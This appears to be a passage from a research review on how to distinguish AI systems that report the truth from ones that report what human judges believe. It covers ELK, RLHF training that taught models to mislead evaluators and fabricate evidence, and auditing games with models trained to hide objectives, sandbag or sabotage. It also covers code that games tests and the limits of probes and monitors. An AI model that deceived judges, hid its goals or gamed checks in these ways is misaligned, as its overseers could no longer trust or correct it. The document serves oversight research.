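The two candidates differ only where the judge is mistaken, so the judge gets every disputed case wrong. In the table, the only disputed case is the fake. In the earlier calculation, the judge's chance of being right on a disputed case, p, was 0.4, and more labels made the wrong candidate more likely to win. Here p is 0, so a single disputed case is enough to make the truth-reporting candidate lose. Suppose people label 1,000 videos and are fooled by fakes in ten of them. The belief-reporting candidate matches all 1,000 labels, while the truth-reporting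 candidate matches only 990 because it correctly identifies the ten fakes.

A value of 0.4 could arise if the owner sent someone to check the vault in 40% of the disputed cases. But if the owner kept only the labels from those inspections, p would be 1 and a single label would be enough. So knowing which labels to trust can be more useful than collecting more of them.

Discarding every case that might fool the judge, without adding inspections to replace them, only leaves the candidates tied. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that a list of answers without mistakes gives an AI no reason to prefer telling the truth to telling people what they already think. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that training would produce the truth-reporting candidate anyway. They reject the method because they want one that works in the worst case, and they can't rule out that training would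 produce the other candidate.

### Labels from someone who knows more

One way to tell the candidates apart is to get labels from a person with inside knowledge. Christiano and colleagues imagine a trusted operator who runs the vault by hand, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find, and the operator exploits one of them. An observer might check for a few others, find nothing, and conclude that the diamond is safe. The operator's label then counts against any candidate that imitates the observer.

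A candidate that imitates a more thorough person, one who checks for all hundred weaknesses, would still match the operator's labels. It would fail if the AI found an attack that no human understands, such as one that uses an obscure property of transistors to corrupt the camera's memory. The operator has therefore eliminated one belief-reporting candidate but left a better-informed one in place. Christiano and colleagues think the same would happen if AI assistants improved the operator's understanding, because training a model to predict the world may take far fewer resources than explaining to people what it has learned.

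*ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's report on a contest for ideas on this problem, describes a proposal for testing the candidates without asking a person for the answer. The test uses pairs of worlds that look the same on camera. In one, the diamond is safe, and in the other, someone has hacked the camera and stolen the diamond. A belief-reporting candidate has to give the same answer in both, so the proposal rewards different answers in order to favour candidates that respond to what is actually happening. But this reward doesn't establish which answer is correct in each world.

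### Where systematic mistakes come from

The vault is imaginary, but people do make this kind of mistake, sometimes because the evidence hides the decisive fact. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but seemed, from the camera's angle, to be holding it, and people gave it a good rating.

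In other cases the judge can see everything but lacks the expertise to interpret it. Lang and Forré give the example of a mathematical proof, which a person can read in full without being able to tell if it is correct. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) measured human accuracy on a task where language models are much better than people. Five annotators labelled 100 test examples with about 60% accuracy. Their labels were perfectly consistent, so a check for contradictions would not have revealed the errors.

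When the judgement is about values, the person may also have no settled view to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two collections of human ratings and found that inconsistent answers were skewed in particular directions. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. If the inconsistency had been random error, leaving those people out should have reduced the noise without moving the averages so far.

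People may also fail to notice when a recorded answer isn't theirs. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), participants compared pieces of text and missed 91% of the cases where the researcher had secretly swapped their choice. Wu also corrupted the labels used to train reward models. The reward signal halved only after a sixth to a third of the labels were corrupted, but the usual measure of accuracy barely changed. Asking judges to confirm their answers, or checking a reward model's overall accuracy, may therefore miss a serious problem.

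### Training that rewards looking right

The mistakes described so far exist before any candidate learns from them, but training can add more. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots, people rate a model's outputs and a reward model learns to predict the ratings. Further training then pushes the original model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to approve a certain kind of wrong answer, this process favours it.

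*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure the effect with human judges. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The judges didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

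The researchers trained the question-answering model separately with two reward models, one built from ratings of similar arguments and the other from general chatbot preferences. For programming, they rewarded code that passed the two easiest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

| Task and reward | Judges' error rate, before → after RLHF | Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before → after RLHF |
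|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Judges also approved more outputs after RLHF, by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points respectively, while the share of correct outputs barely rose. Anyone choosing between the two versions of the model by approval would have picked the trained one every time, whose errors were harder to spot. With the task-specific reward, judges were right about only 41.5% of outputs after training, which is worse than guessing and close to the p = 0.4 of the earlier calculation. But that figure covers all outputs, and Wen and colleagues didn't ask anyone to choose between candidates.

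The judges don't seem to have become careless. Those who checked programs spent slightly longer on them after RLHF (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of judges in the three set-ups, so the result can't be due to a few gullible people. The trained question-answering model made up more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read. In one example, its program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the program from the model before RLHF. The error in the earlier program was easy to find because the code was neatly divided into parts.

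In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) challenged these results after examining the code. In the question-answering task, the reward models never received the passage, so they could not check whether an answer was right. The model being trained received only the beginning of the passage, which in about 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model learned to pick the same letter about 98% of the time.

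They then retrained using the general reward, with a newer model, the full passages and a written reasoning step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original set-up had shown no improvement. In another run, they kept their other changes but again hid the passage from the reward model and cut it short for the model being trained. Accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't retrain the programming model, where the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. They also didn't repeat the study with human judges, so it is unclear how often people would misjudge the corrected model.

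Wen told Chandna and colleagues that the passage was left out deliberately, because human judges in earlier research hadn't seen the whole text either. They reply that those judges had other aids. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that this experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary training. Their criticism seems right for the question-answering results. A reward model without the passage fairly represents a judge who can't see the decisive fact, but the model being trained usually lacked that fact too. Training could therefore hardly have produced a candidate that reported the truth, whereas in the vault the prediction model has the information that people lack.

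Later evidence is consistent with Wen and colleagues' claim, though it measures something slightly different. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%, a 48% increase on the baseline. In a marketplace scenario, four kinds of misleading language also became more common: empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering, which means using true statements to give a false impression. These results show that ratings and misleading language can rise together, but they don't show how often a reader would believe something false.

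### Allowing for what the judge believed

A judge's wrong answers can be useful to someone who knows how the judge goes wrong. Suppose the owner of the vault knew that the judge was mistaken in every disputed case. The owner could reverse the judge's answers, or pick the candidate that the judge rejected. But that rule would be disastrous if the judge were right, because it would select a faulty candidate. To tell these situations apart, the owner needs to know something about what the judge believed and why.

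Lang and Forré turn this idea into a formal method for linking feedback to what the judge thinks happened. When a person praises the robot hand in front of the ball, the system can infer that they like grasping if it knows they thought they saw a grasp.

Their model describes behaviour by a list of features that matter to the judge. Let λᵢ(ξ) be how strongly feature i is really present in behaviour ξ, and εᵢ(o) how strongly the judge believes it is present after seeing observation o. Let rᵢ be how much the judge likes that feature. Then

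true value of the behaviour = Σ λᵢ(ξ) rᵢ

judge's score = Σ εᵢ(o) rᵢ

The sums run over all the features. The judge's likes and dislikes are the same in both formulas, so a learner that knows λ and ε can work out r from the scores and then use it to find the true value of any behaviour.

One of Lang and Forré's examples is a code reviewer who cares about vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The table uses Lang and Forré's feature strengths. The scores assume, for illustration, that the reviewer weights the four features at −5, −2, 1 and 3, respectively.

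| Code | Vulnerability seen | Syntax errors seen | Simplicity seen | Validity seen | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 0 (really 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Program D has a vulnerability that the reviewer missed. Its score of 3 gives the weight for validity. The scores for A and B then give −2 for syntax errors and 1 for simplicity, and C fits these values. But the reviewer thinks that none of the programs has a vulnerability, so the weight for vulnerabilities never affects a score and could be −5, 0 or 100. A learner could therefore fit all of the feedback and still reward code with vulnerabilities.

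Lang and Forré call the remaining uncertainty about true values the *ambiguity*, and give an exact expression for it:

ambiguity = Λ(ker(E) ∩ V)

Here V is the set of weights that prior knowledge allows, and ker(E) is the set of changes to the weights that leave all the judge's scores unchanged. Λ converts those changes into differences in the value of real behaviour. In the example, any change to the vulnerability weight is in ker(E), and it alters the value of every program that has a vulnerability.

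The ambiguity disappears if no such change affects real behaviour. This is guaranteed if the true features of every possible behaviour can be written as a weighted sum of feature lists that the judge believed they saw. In the code example, adding one program, E, is enough to meet this condition. E is valid and has a vulnerability that the reviewer notices. The reviewer scores it −2, so the missing weight must be −5. The method now gives the right value for D, although the reviewer still hasn't noticed what is wrong with that program.

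Prior knowledge can also fill such a gap. In another of their examples, a child's ratings of three stories don't determine how much she likes scary ones. If the learner already knows that her liking for scariness is exactly opposite to her liking for moral lessons, it can work out both from the ratings.

These results depend on knowing what the reviewer believed. A learner that assumed the reviewer had seen everything would have to fit scores of 3 and −2 to D and E, which have the same features. Least squares would then give vulnerabilities a weight of −2.5, half the real penalty. Avoiding this error requires someone to know that the reviewer overlooked the problem in D, which nobody knows in the hardest cases.

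Lang and Forré acknowledge that an exact model of a person's beliefs is unrealistic. They prove that a broader model is enough if it can represent every combination of true values and feedback that the exact model allows and leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building one from the internal features of large AI models, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test this preliminary proposal.

### When only a few candidates resemble the truth

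Another approach avoids asking people about the disputed cases at all. Burns, Ye and colleagues, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, look for the truth directly in a language model's internal activity. Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), gives the model each question twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no". A small classifier reads the internal activity and gives a probability that each version is true, p₊ and p₋. Training adjusts the classifier to minimise

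(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

over all the questions. The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, and the second is small when one of them is close to zero, which rules out answering 50% to everything. The method doesn't use any labels during training.

Collin Burns argued in 2022 that an approach like this could eventually separate what a very capable model treats as true from what people believe. His argument has four steps:

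1. A model that is good at predicting text will represent whether a statement is true, because true text tends to be followed by more true text.
2. Truth has a logical structure that few other features share, since a statement and its negation can't both be true.
3. The model will consistently represent only a small number of features with this structure. "What is true" and "what a person would say" are likely to be among them, but what some particular celebrity would say is not, unless the text brings it up.
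4. A search can find all of them, and a few bits of information will then pick out the right one.

Burns thought that one to three bits would probably be enough, which corresponds to choosing among two to eight candidates. He added that even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, wouldn't be very different. That is reasonable if the judge is reliable, because extra candidates then require few additional labels. But a judge who is right 60% of the time provides only about 0.03 bits per answer on an evenly split question, so three bits would take at least a hundred answers. A judge who is right less than half the time would point to the wrong candidate.

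Burns's most promising idea is a way to choose between the last two candidates, "what a person would say" and "what is true", without a judge who knows the answers. On questions that no person can answer, the first should give a probability near 50%, while the second should give a confident yes or no if the model has worked out the answer. A person would only have to find some questions that are beyond human knowledge, which is much easier than answering them.

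The idea works best when people are aware that they don't know the answer. In the vault, the person who sees the fake is sure that the diamond is safe, so both candidates answer confidently. The difference would have to show up on other questions, and the feature people identify there would have to mean the same thing in the vault. A candidate that reports what the best-informed expert would believe could be confident on many questions that baffle most people and still be wrong about an attack that no expert understands.

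Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, dispute the second step. A classifier could base its answers on any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. It would set p₊ to 1 and p₋ to 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. The probabilities would always add up to one and the smaller would always be zero, so the CCS formula would give a perfect score of 0. With 100 questions, there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to assign the answers, more than 10³⁰, and all of them score perfectly. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that any CCS classifier can be converted into one that gives an arbitrary set of answers and has the same score under a slightly corrected formula.

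These proofs show only that such classifiers exist, and the kind used in practice may be unable to express most of them. Farquhar and colleagues state that the result depends on which features training favours, so they tested what CCS actually finds. They asked whether film reviews were positive or negative and added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each prompt. CCS and two simpler methods, applied to the internal activity of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, fell to 50% accuracy on the reviews. Many of the CCS classifiers instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

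In a more realistic test, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews and gave a randomly chosen opinion of each review as hers. The classifiers learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. In a third test, the prompt described Alice's general views but did not give her opinion of each text. Almost half of the CCS classifiers still learned to predict her opinion on the texts her views applied to. They differed from the rest only in their random starting point.

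These experiments don't refute Burns's third step. He allowed that a model might represent a particular person's opinion when the text brings it up, and the prompts stated Alice's opinion. A defender could also argue that "Banana" is easy to eliminate, because it would be useless on any questions without the added words. But real text is full of people's opinions, and someone applying the method may not know that a text includes one like Alice's. Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated methods to have the same trouble distinguishing a model's own knowledge from its simulation of someone else's.

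Later work supports part of each position. The method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* reached 80% accuracy on the task where people managed 60%, and matched training on correct labels. So a method can get better answers from a model than people could have supplied. The paper also includes a task designed to make the method fail, in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method couldn't discover this, because nothing connects the sun with the model's idea of a good poem. The method works only if the intended concept is already prominent in the model.

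Burns's argument therefore assumes that the model represents the truth on questions people can't answer, that a search can find this representation, and that few other representations pass the same tests. His critics can challenge the argument without showing that these assumptions are false. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so one plausible counterexample is enough for them. Farquhar and colleagues need only show that some other feature can be more prominent than the truth.

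### Whether easy cases can settle hard ones

Easy cases alone can't distinguish a candidate that reports the truth from one that reports what a person would believe, because both give the same answers on them. Any preference between the two has to come from how the system learns. If the truth is easy to read from the model's internal activity, the first candidate may be simpler than the second, which has to work out what a person would think, and training may favour it. This seems plausible when the model's internal description of the world resembles ours, for example when it records where every object is.

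Two things could reverse the preference. First, a language model trained on human writing has had a lot of practice predicting what people would say, so belief-reporting may be simple for it. Second, a model that predicts the world better than we do may not use our concepts. Christiano and colleagues point out that the best such model might contain nothing that corresponds neatly to "diamond" or "robber". The truth-reporting candidate would then need a complicated way to translate the model's concepts into ours, while the belief-reporting candidate could still work from the video.

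In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that train on easy cases and methods that use no labels. They argue that earlier tests were too easy, and they built datasets with three features that real data often have: something more prominent than the truth, an uneven mix of right and wrong answers, and questions to which the model can't give a definite answer. No method was reliable on any of the three, and combining methods helped only partly.

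## Choosing by internal features when the outputs match

When the candidates give the same answers, a judge can still look at how they reach them. A classifier that detects cows and one that detects grass do different calculations, even on a photograph where both answer "cow". In 2024, the AI safety researcher Sam Marks framed this idea as a problem he called *discriminating behaviourally identical classifiers*.

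Two classifiers, C₁ and C₂, give the same output on every input in an ambiguous set. One of them is less accurate on the wider range of inputs that people care about, and the judge has to say which. The judge may examine both classifiers' internal activity on the ambiguous inputs and may use general data, such as the text that a language model learned from. The judge never gets a correct label for an input on which the classifiers disagree, since that would show which one was right.

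In the strict version of the problem, the judge has no disputed inputs from the task. In one of Marks's later examples, every chest X-ray with pneumonia comes from one hospital and every X-ray without it comes from another, so a classifier can learn to recognise the hospital. Getting a disputed input might mean moving sick patients between hospitals.

In the relaxed version, the judge has disputed inputs but no labels for them. The vault is an example, because the owner can watch the video of the fake diamond without knowing it is fake. DivDis needs more than either version allows, since it uses both the disputed images and their labels.

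Marks doesn't recommend looking inside a model when there is an easier way. He has argued that if people can see a model behaving badly, ordinary training on suitable examples will usually fix the problem better than any method that relies on understanding the model's internals.

### Sparse autoencoders

A network's internal activity is a long list of numbers, and the individual units that produce them, called neurons, rarely have a clear meaning. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that rewrites this activity as a sum of simpler parts:

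x = Σ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Here x is the activity at one point in the network. Each vᵢ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is active. The constant b is the same for every input, and ε(x) is the error, the part of x that the other terms don't capture. Training penalises both the size of this error and the total strength of the active features, so most features are inactive on any given input. Researchers hope that each feature then stands for something a person can recognise, such as female pronouns.

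Unlike concept scores, an SAE doesn't need anyone to supply the concepts, but someone still has to work out what each feature means. People usually do this by reading the passages that activate the feature most strongly and checking which words it makes the model more likely to produce.

### Removing features that shouldn't matter

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used SAEs to solve a simple case of the strict problem. They tested their method, SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), on a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses using short professional biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly.

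The researchers built the classifier by adding a final layer to Pythia-70M, a small language model. They then applied SHIFT in four steps:

1. Find the features that most affect the classifier's accuracy on the training biographies.
2. Have a person decide whether each feature is relevant to the task.
3. Switch off the irrelevant ones by setting fᵢ to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same biographies with those features still off.

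A feature's effect is the change in the classifier's loss when the feature is switched off, where the loss is −log of the probability given to the correct label. If switching off a feature lowers that probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the loss rises by about 0.41, which is the feature's effect. Testing every feature separately would take too long, so the researchers approximated the effects. Ranking features by effect gives the person a short list to read, but it doesn't separate good features from bad ones, because gender and profession are equally useful on the training biographies.

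The researchers judged 55 of the 67 listed features irrelevant, including some that promoted language associated with women. They then tested the classifiers on a set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. A classifier that ignores gender should match the gender label about 50% of the time on this set.

| Classifier | Accuracy for profession | Accuracy for gender | Profession accuracy in worst group |
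|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed by people | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed using balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Because the four groups are the same size, these figures also give the classifier's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar biographies. The original classifier correctly labeled about 99% of the male professors and female nurses, but only about 24% of the female professors and male nurses. Removing the features raised accuracy on the unfamiliar biographies to about 84% and lowered it on the familiar ones to about 92%. Retraining then raised accuracy to about 91% on the unfamiliar biographies and 95% on the familiar ones. Gender still predicted every training label, but retraining didn't bring back much of the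 gender bias, presumably because the features that carried gender were off.

For the classifier in the fourth row of the table, the researchers used the balanced labels to find the 55 features that contributed most to recognising gender. This gives a useful comparison for the judges, who worked without those labels and did equally well overall and better on the worst group.

### What the person contributed

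In SHIFT, a person says what ought to matter. The judges knew that the task was to recognise professions, so they could reject a feature that responded to "she" without knowing the right answer for any disputed biography, as with the drain in the chest X-rays.

The procedure also required features that people could interpret. When Marks and colleagues tried it with neurons, they could interpret almost none of them and gave up. Even when they used the balanced labels to choose 55 neurons to remove, profession accuracy reached only 75.5%. Elsewhere in the study, crowd workers rated SAE features as significantly more interpretable than neurons, but they didn't judge which features the biography classifier should use.

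The researchers made that judgement themselves, so the result is limited evidence about other judges. Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a way to remove unwanted signals without knowing in advance what they are. But they had selected the biographies so that gender would match profession, so they had reason to expect gender among the features. A fairer test would use judges who didn't know what was wrong with the data and record how often they disagreed.

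The task was also easy because gender is a familiar idea with its own vocabulary and is plainly different from profession. Marks himself describes the interpretation as trivial and sees this as a reason to look for similar cases, where the features are easy to understand but the outputs don't help.

One of his suggestions is a version of the vault in which a classifier has to report whether the diamond is safe. If a bad classifier only predicts what the sensors will show, its answers should always depend on features that represent the cameras. A good classifier shouldn't need those features as much, so a judge could look for them without having to recognise a feature that represents truth.

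### When the features are as hard to judge as the answers

Marks expects SHIFT to fail on the general problem of choosing between classifiers that report what is true and classifiers that report what people believe. A capable model might have one feature for "true" and another for "true according to smart humans". Both would be active on statements that people correctly accept and inactive on those that people correctly reject. The judge would then have the same difficulty choosing between the features as between the classifiers.

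The difficulty arises partly because people interpret a feature by reading the passages that activate it. This amounts to studying the feature's inputs and outputs, which the judge had already tried unsuccessfully with the classifiers. Marks hopes the connections between features will help. For instance, a feature for what people believe might receive information from features about human expertise, while a feature for truth might not. He offers this as a direction for research, and it depends on interpreting those other features correctly.

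Like a list of concepts, an SAE can leave out the feature that matters. In the biography study, the error term ε(x) accounted for 1–15% of the variation in the network's activity. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that anything the SAEs miss remains uninterpretable.

Whether SHIFT solved the strict problem is also disputed. To interpret the features, the researchers looked at examples from The Pile, a large collection of general text. One reader of Marks's proposal objected that this collection must contain passages about people like male nurses and female professors, on which a gender classifier and a profession classifier would disagree. Such passages could have helped the researchers label the features. On this view, the experiment was closer to the relaxed problem.

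Marks replied that the training biographies alone would probably have been enough, because a judge would have seen that some features were active only on female pronouns. He conceded that this wouldn't strictly rule out a feature that responds to female pronouns only when they refer to a nurse, but he thought such a feature too strange to take seriously.

He is probably right about pronouns. A label applies to a whole biography, while a feature is active on particular words, so even a biography of a female nurse can show whether a feature responds to "she" or to "patients". The objection is stronger for more abstract features. The sentence "Paris is in France" is both true and believed, so a judge would need a sentence that is only one of these to tell which property a feature responds to. Marks accepts that odd alternatives could be harder to rule out in larger models with subtler behaviour.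 Interpreting the same features with and without The Pile would show how much the outside text contributed in this case.

### Tests against simpler methods

SHIFT's success on the biographies is less impressive because deleting gendered words from them can match its performance. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* argues that the task is too easy to validate SHIFT, because features tied to particular words are enough to solve it.

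This doesn't mean that SHIFT failed, because switching off the features could have left enough traces of gender for the classifier to recover it, and the experiment showed that it didn't. But a judge who can recognise a feature for "she" can also recognise the word "she", so the SAE may have added little to what the judge could have done with the text. *SHIFT relies on token-level features* attributes the problem to the dataset and doesn't conclude that SHIFT is a bad method. A better test would use a spurious feature that no list of words could remove.

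*Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* proposes that interpretability methods should be tested by whether they beat other methods "in a fair fight". For SHIFT, a fair comparison would give the judges of both methods the same data and the same time. The original study included one competing method, which restricted the classifier to scores for a set of concepts. That method reached 83.3% accuracy for profession, compared with 88.5% for SHIFT before retraining, but it was evidently not the strongest alternative.

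Later work turned SHIFT into an automatic test for SAEs. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) start with a classifier that has learned two signals, such as profession and gender. They switch off a few features linked with the unwanted signal and measure how much accuracy on the intended one improves. No person reads the features, so a high score would show that an SAE separates the two signals, but not that a judge could tell which features belonged to which. Karvonen and colleagues also report that simpler baselines outperform SAEs on several of the benchmark's tasks.

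Even as a test of SAEs, this measure seems unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran it five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. With ten features switched off, the average score was 0.174, and two SAEs would have to differ by at least 0.031 to be reliably distinguished by a single run of each. With 500 features switched off, scores fell as SAEs were trained, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. On artificial data with known correct features, SAEs that had recovered those features more accurately tended to score lower when the test switched off many features.

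Chanin concludes that researchers shouldn't use this measure to evaluate SAEs. The result means that a rising score on the automatic test is poor evidence that newer SAEs would give a judge better features to choose from. It doesn't count against the choices people made in the biography study, where balanced labels confirmed the improvement.

### Auditing studies

In an *auditing game*, investigators usually get one model with a flaw deliberately trained into it and have to work out what the flaw is. This is harder than choosing from a short list, where the judge knows what to compare, but it tests whether people can use internal evidence when they don't know what they are looking for.

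The best-known game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025). The model had odd habits that looked unrelated, such as putting chocolate in recipes. Its training had taught it that reward models favour these habits even though users don't, and had taught it not to admit what it was doing. Three of four human teams found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026).

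Internal features could expose the link between the habits, because when the model showed these habits, the idea of a reward model's biases was active in it and affected its outputs. But Marks has since written that the study didn't establish that using internal features was the most effective way to win, and that some purely behavioural methods also worked well. With only four teams, it would also be hard to separate a tool's value from its users' skill.

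A human team did much worse in a game against determined opponents. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) gave the team five models, some of which performed below their true abilities in certain tests. The team had to distinguish these from harmless models that the opponents had given distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. It misclassified most of the models, both when it could use prompts and internal probes and later when it could also train the models.

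The probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, correctly pointed to deception in one model. They also gave false alarms, and the team found their readings hard to interpret and check. SAEs seemed promising, but the team tried them only after learning the answers, which is weak evidence that they would have helped during the game. Taylor, Black and colleagues caution that results from one team and a handful of models can't give reliable success rates.

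Human auditors are scarce, and they can't replay a game after learning the answer. Researchers have therefore begun to replace them with AI investigators, which can start over many times with different tools. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an AI investigator solved the hidden-objective game in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many investigators raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to winning.

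Sheshadri and colleagues found less benefit from examining models' internals. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and gave an AI investigator a different set of tools in each test. The investigator could make ten guesses about the behaviour and succeeded if any was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using any internal information. It used another model to write many varied openings for the tested model to continue.

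The value of internal tools depended on how the researchers had trained the models to adopt and conceal the hidden behaviour. On the easiest group of models, the average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with internal tools. On models trained more strongly against confessing, the rate fell by three to four percentage points when internal tools were added. SAEs in particular gave little benefit on any group.

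Tools that use a model's internal information did help in some cases. One model was unusually sceptical about laws to regulate AI, and the investigator identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). With each of two tools that used no internal information, the investigator identified it in 15 of 16. In another case, a model cheated on programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. The SAE revealed features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and failed to guess the behaviour.

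Sheshadri and colleagues explain this failure by noting that a hypothesis is easier to check than to think of. Internal features could therefore be more useful for choosing between known candidates than these results suggest. An investigator given the options "writes honest code" and "writes code to fit the tests" might have seen immediately that those features were relevant. They didn't test this. Their study also provides little direct evidence about human judges, and Anthropic warns that AI investigators sometimes struggle in ways that people wouldn't, such as losing track of a long investigation.

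A person working with an AI auditing agent did well on a simpler task. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that the pair identified three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two harmless ones. But the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal the sabotage, so this case is very different from one in which good and bad candidates behave alike.

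### Whether internal evidence can convince anyone

Even if a judge correctly identifies a bad candidate from its internal features, other people may not be convinced. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from internal activity alone is unlikely to persuade enough people to take costly action, such as withdrawing an AI system from use. Suppose a probe indicates that a proposed action would have terrible consequences, but nobody can understand how, even after an explanation. Redwood Research doubts that decision-makers would act on the probe's result, however well the probe had done in earlier tests.

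The argument concerns what will convince people, so it doesn't show that internal evidence is wrong or useless. A developer who trusts the evidence could take extra precautions, or use it to study how to prevent the problem. People could also agree beforehand on how to respond if a particular detector gave a warning. And a judge choosing between two biography classifiers may not need to persuade anyone else.

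But SHIFT also supports part of the argument. The main reason to trust the researchers' decisions about the 55 features is that the resulting classifier did well on balanced biographies with known professions. Someone facing the strict problem in practice would have the same list of features but no balanced, labeled biographies to check their decisions against.

Redwood Research thinks internal methods are more promising for finding behaviour that people can judge. Someone who finds a feature for female pronouns, for example, might write a biography of a male nurse and see how the classifier labels it. This takes some care with a capable model, because a thorough enough search might make almost any model look bad. It also works only if someone can judge the new case. In the vault, a feature for the cameras might lead the owner to a video where the candidates disagree, but the owner would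 still have to find out what happened to the diamond.

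## Giving the judge help from AI systems

An AI system may detect things a judge would miss. For example, someone choosing between two programs could ask a language model for an input on which one of them fails. *Scalable oversight* is the general name for methods that let people judge AI outputs they couldn't judge unaided.

Help from AI systems is most useful when it turns the difference between two candidates into something the judge can check, such as a sentence in a document or a single wrong number. A judge who gets only a recommendation has to decide whether to trust it, which may be as hard as the original choice.

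### Asking for an answer

The simplest kind of help is a conversation with a language model. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) found that people who chatted with an unreliable model did substantially better on hard questions than either the model or the same people did alone.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed those data in *Confirmation bias* and became less optimistic. On factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the model were significantly less likely to be right. Many may have succeeded by answering from their own knowledge when they could and accepting the model's answer when they couldn't. This strategy works as long as people know things the model doesn't, but it doesn't require them to spot the model's mistakes.

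In their own experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers told them the model was usually right, and chose the questions so that its direct answer was correct for three of the four. Accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it. People would have scored 75% by always copying the model's direct answer.

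Raising the judge's accuracy from 55% to 75% would cut the number of labels needed to choose between two candidates from 922 to 37, using the Hoeffding bound and allowing a 1% risk of choosing the wrong one. The number falls by a factor of about 25 because it is inversely proportional to the square of the judge's advantage over guessing, which grows from 0.05 to 0.25.

That saving depends on the help adding no systematic error. Suppose one candidate gives the same answers as the model and the other is always right. They disagree only where the model is wrong, and in those cases Recchia and colleagues' participants were right 72 times out of 192 (37.5%). At that accuracy, a choice based on 37 labels would be right about 6% of the time. With 37 labels from a judge who was right 55% of the time on the same cases, it would be right about 73% of the time. Help that raises a judge's average accuracy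 can therefore make the final choice much worse.

Looking things up may not solve this. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues found that people became more confident in a model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

### Critiques

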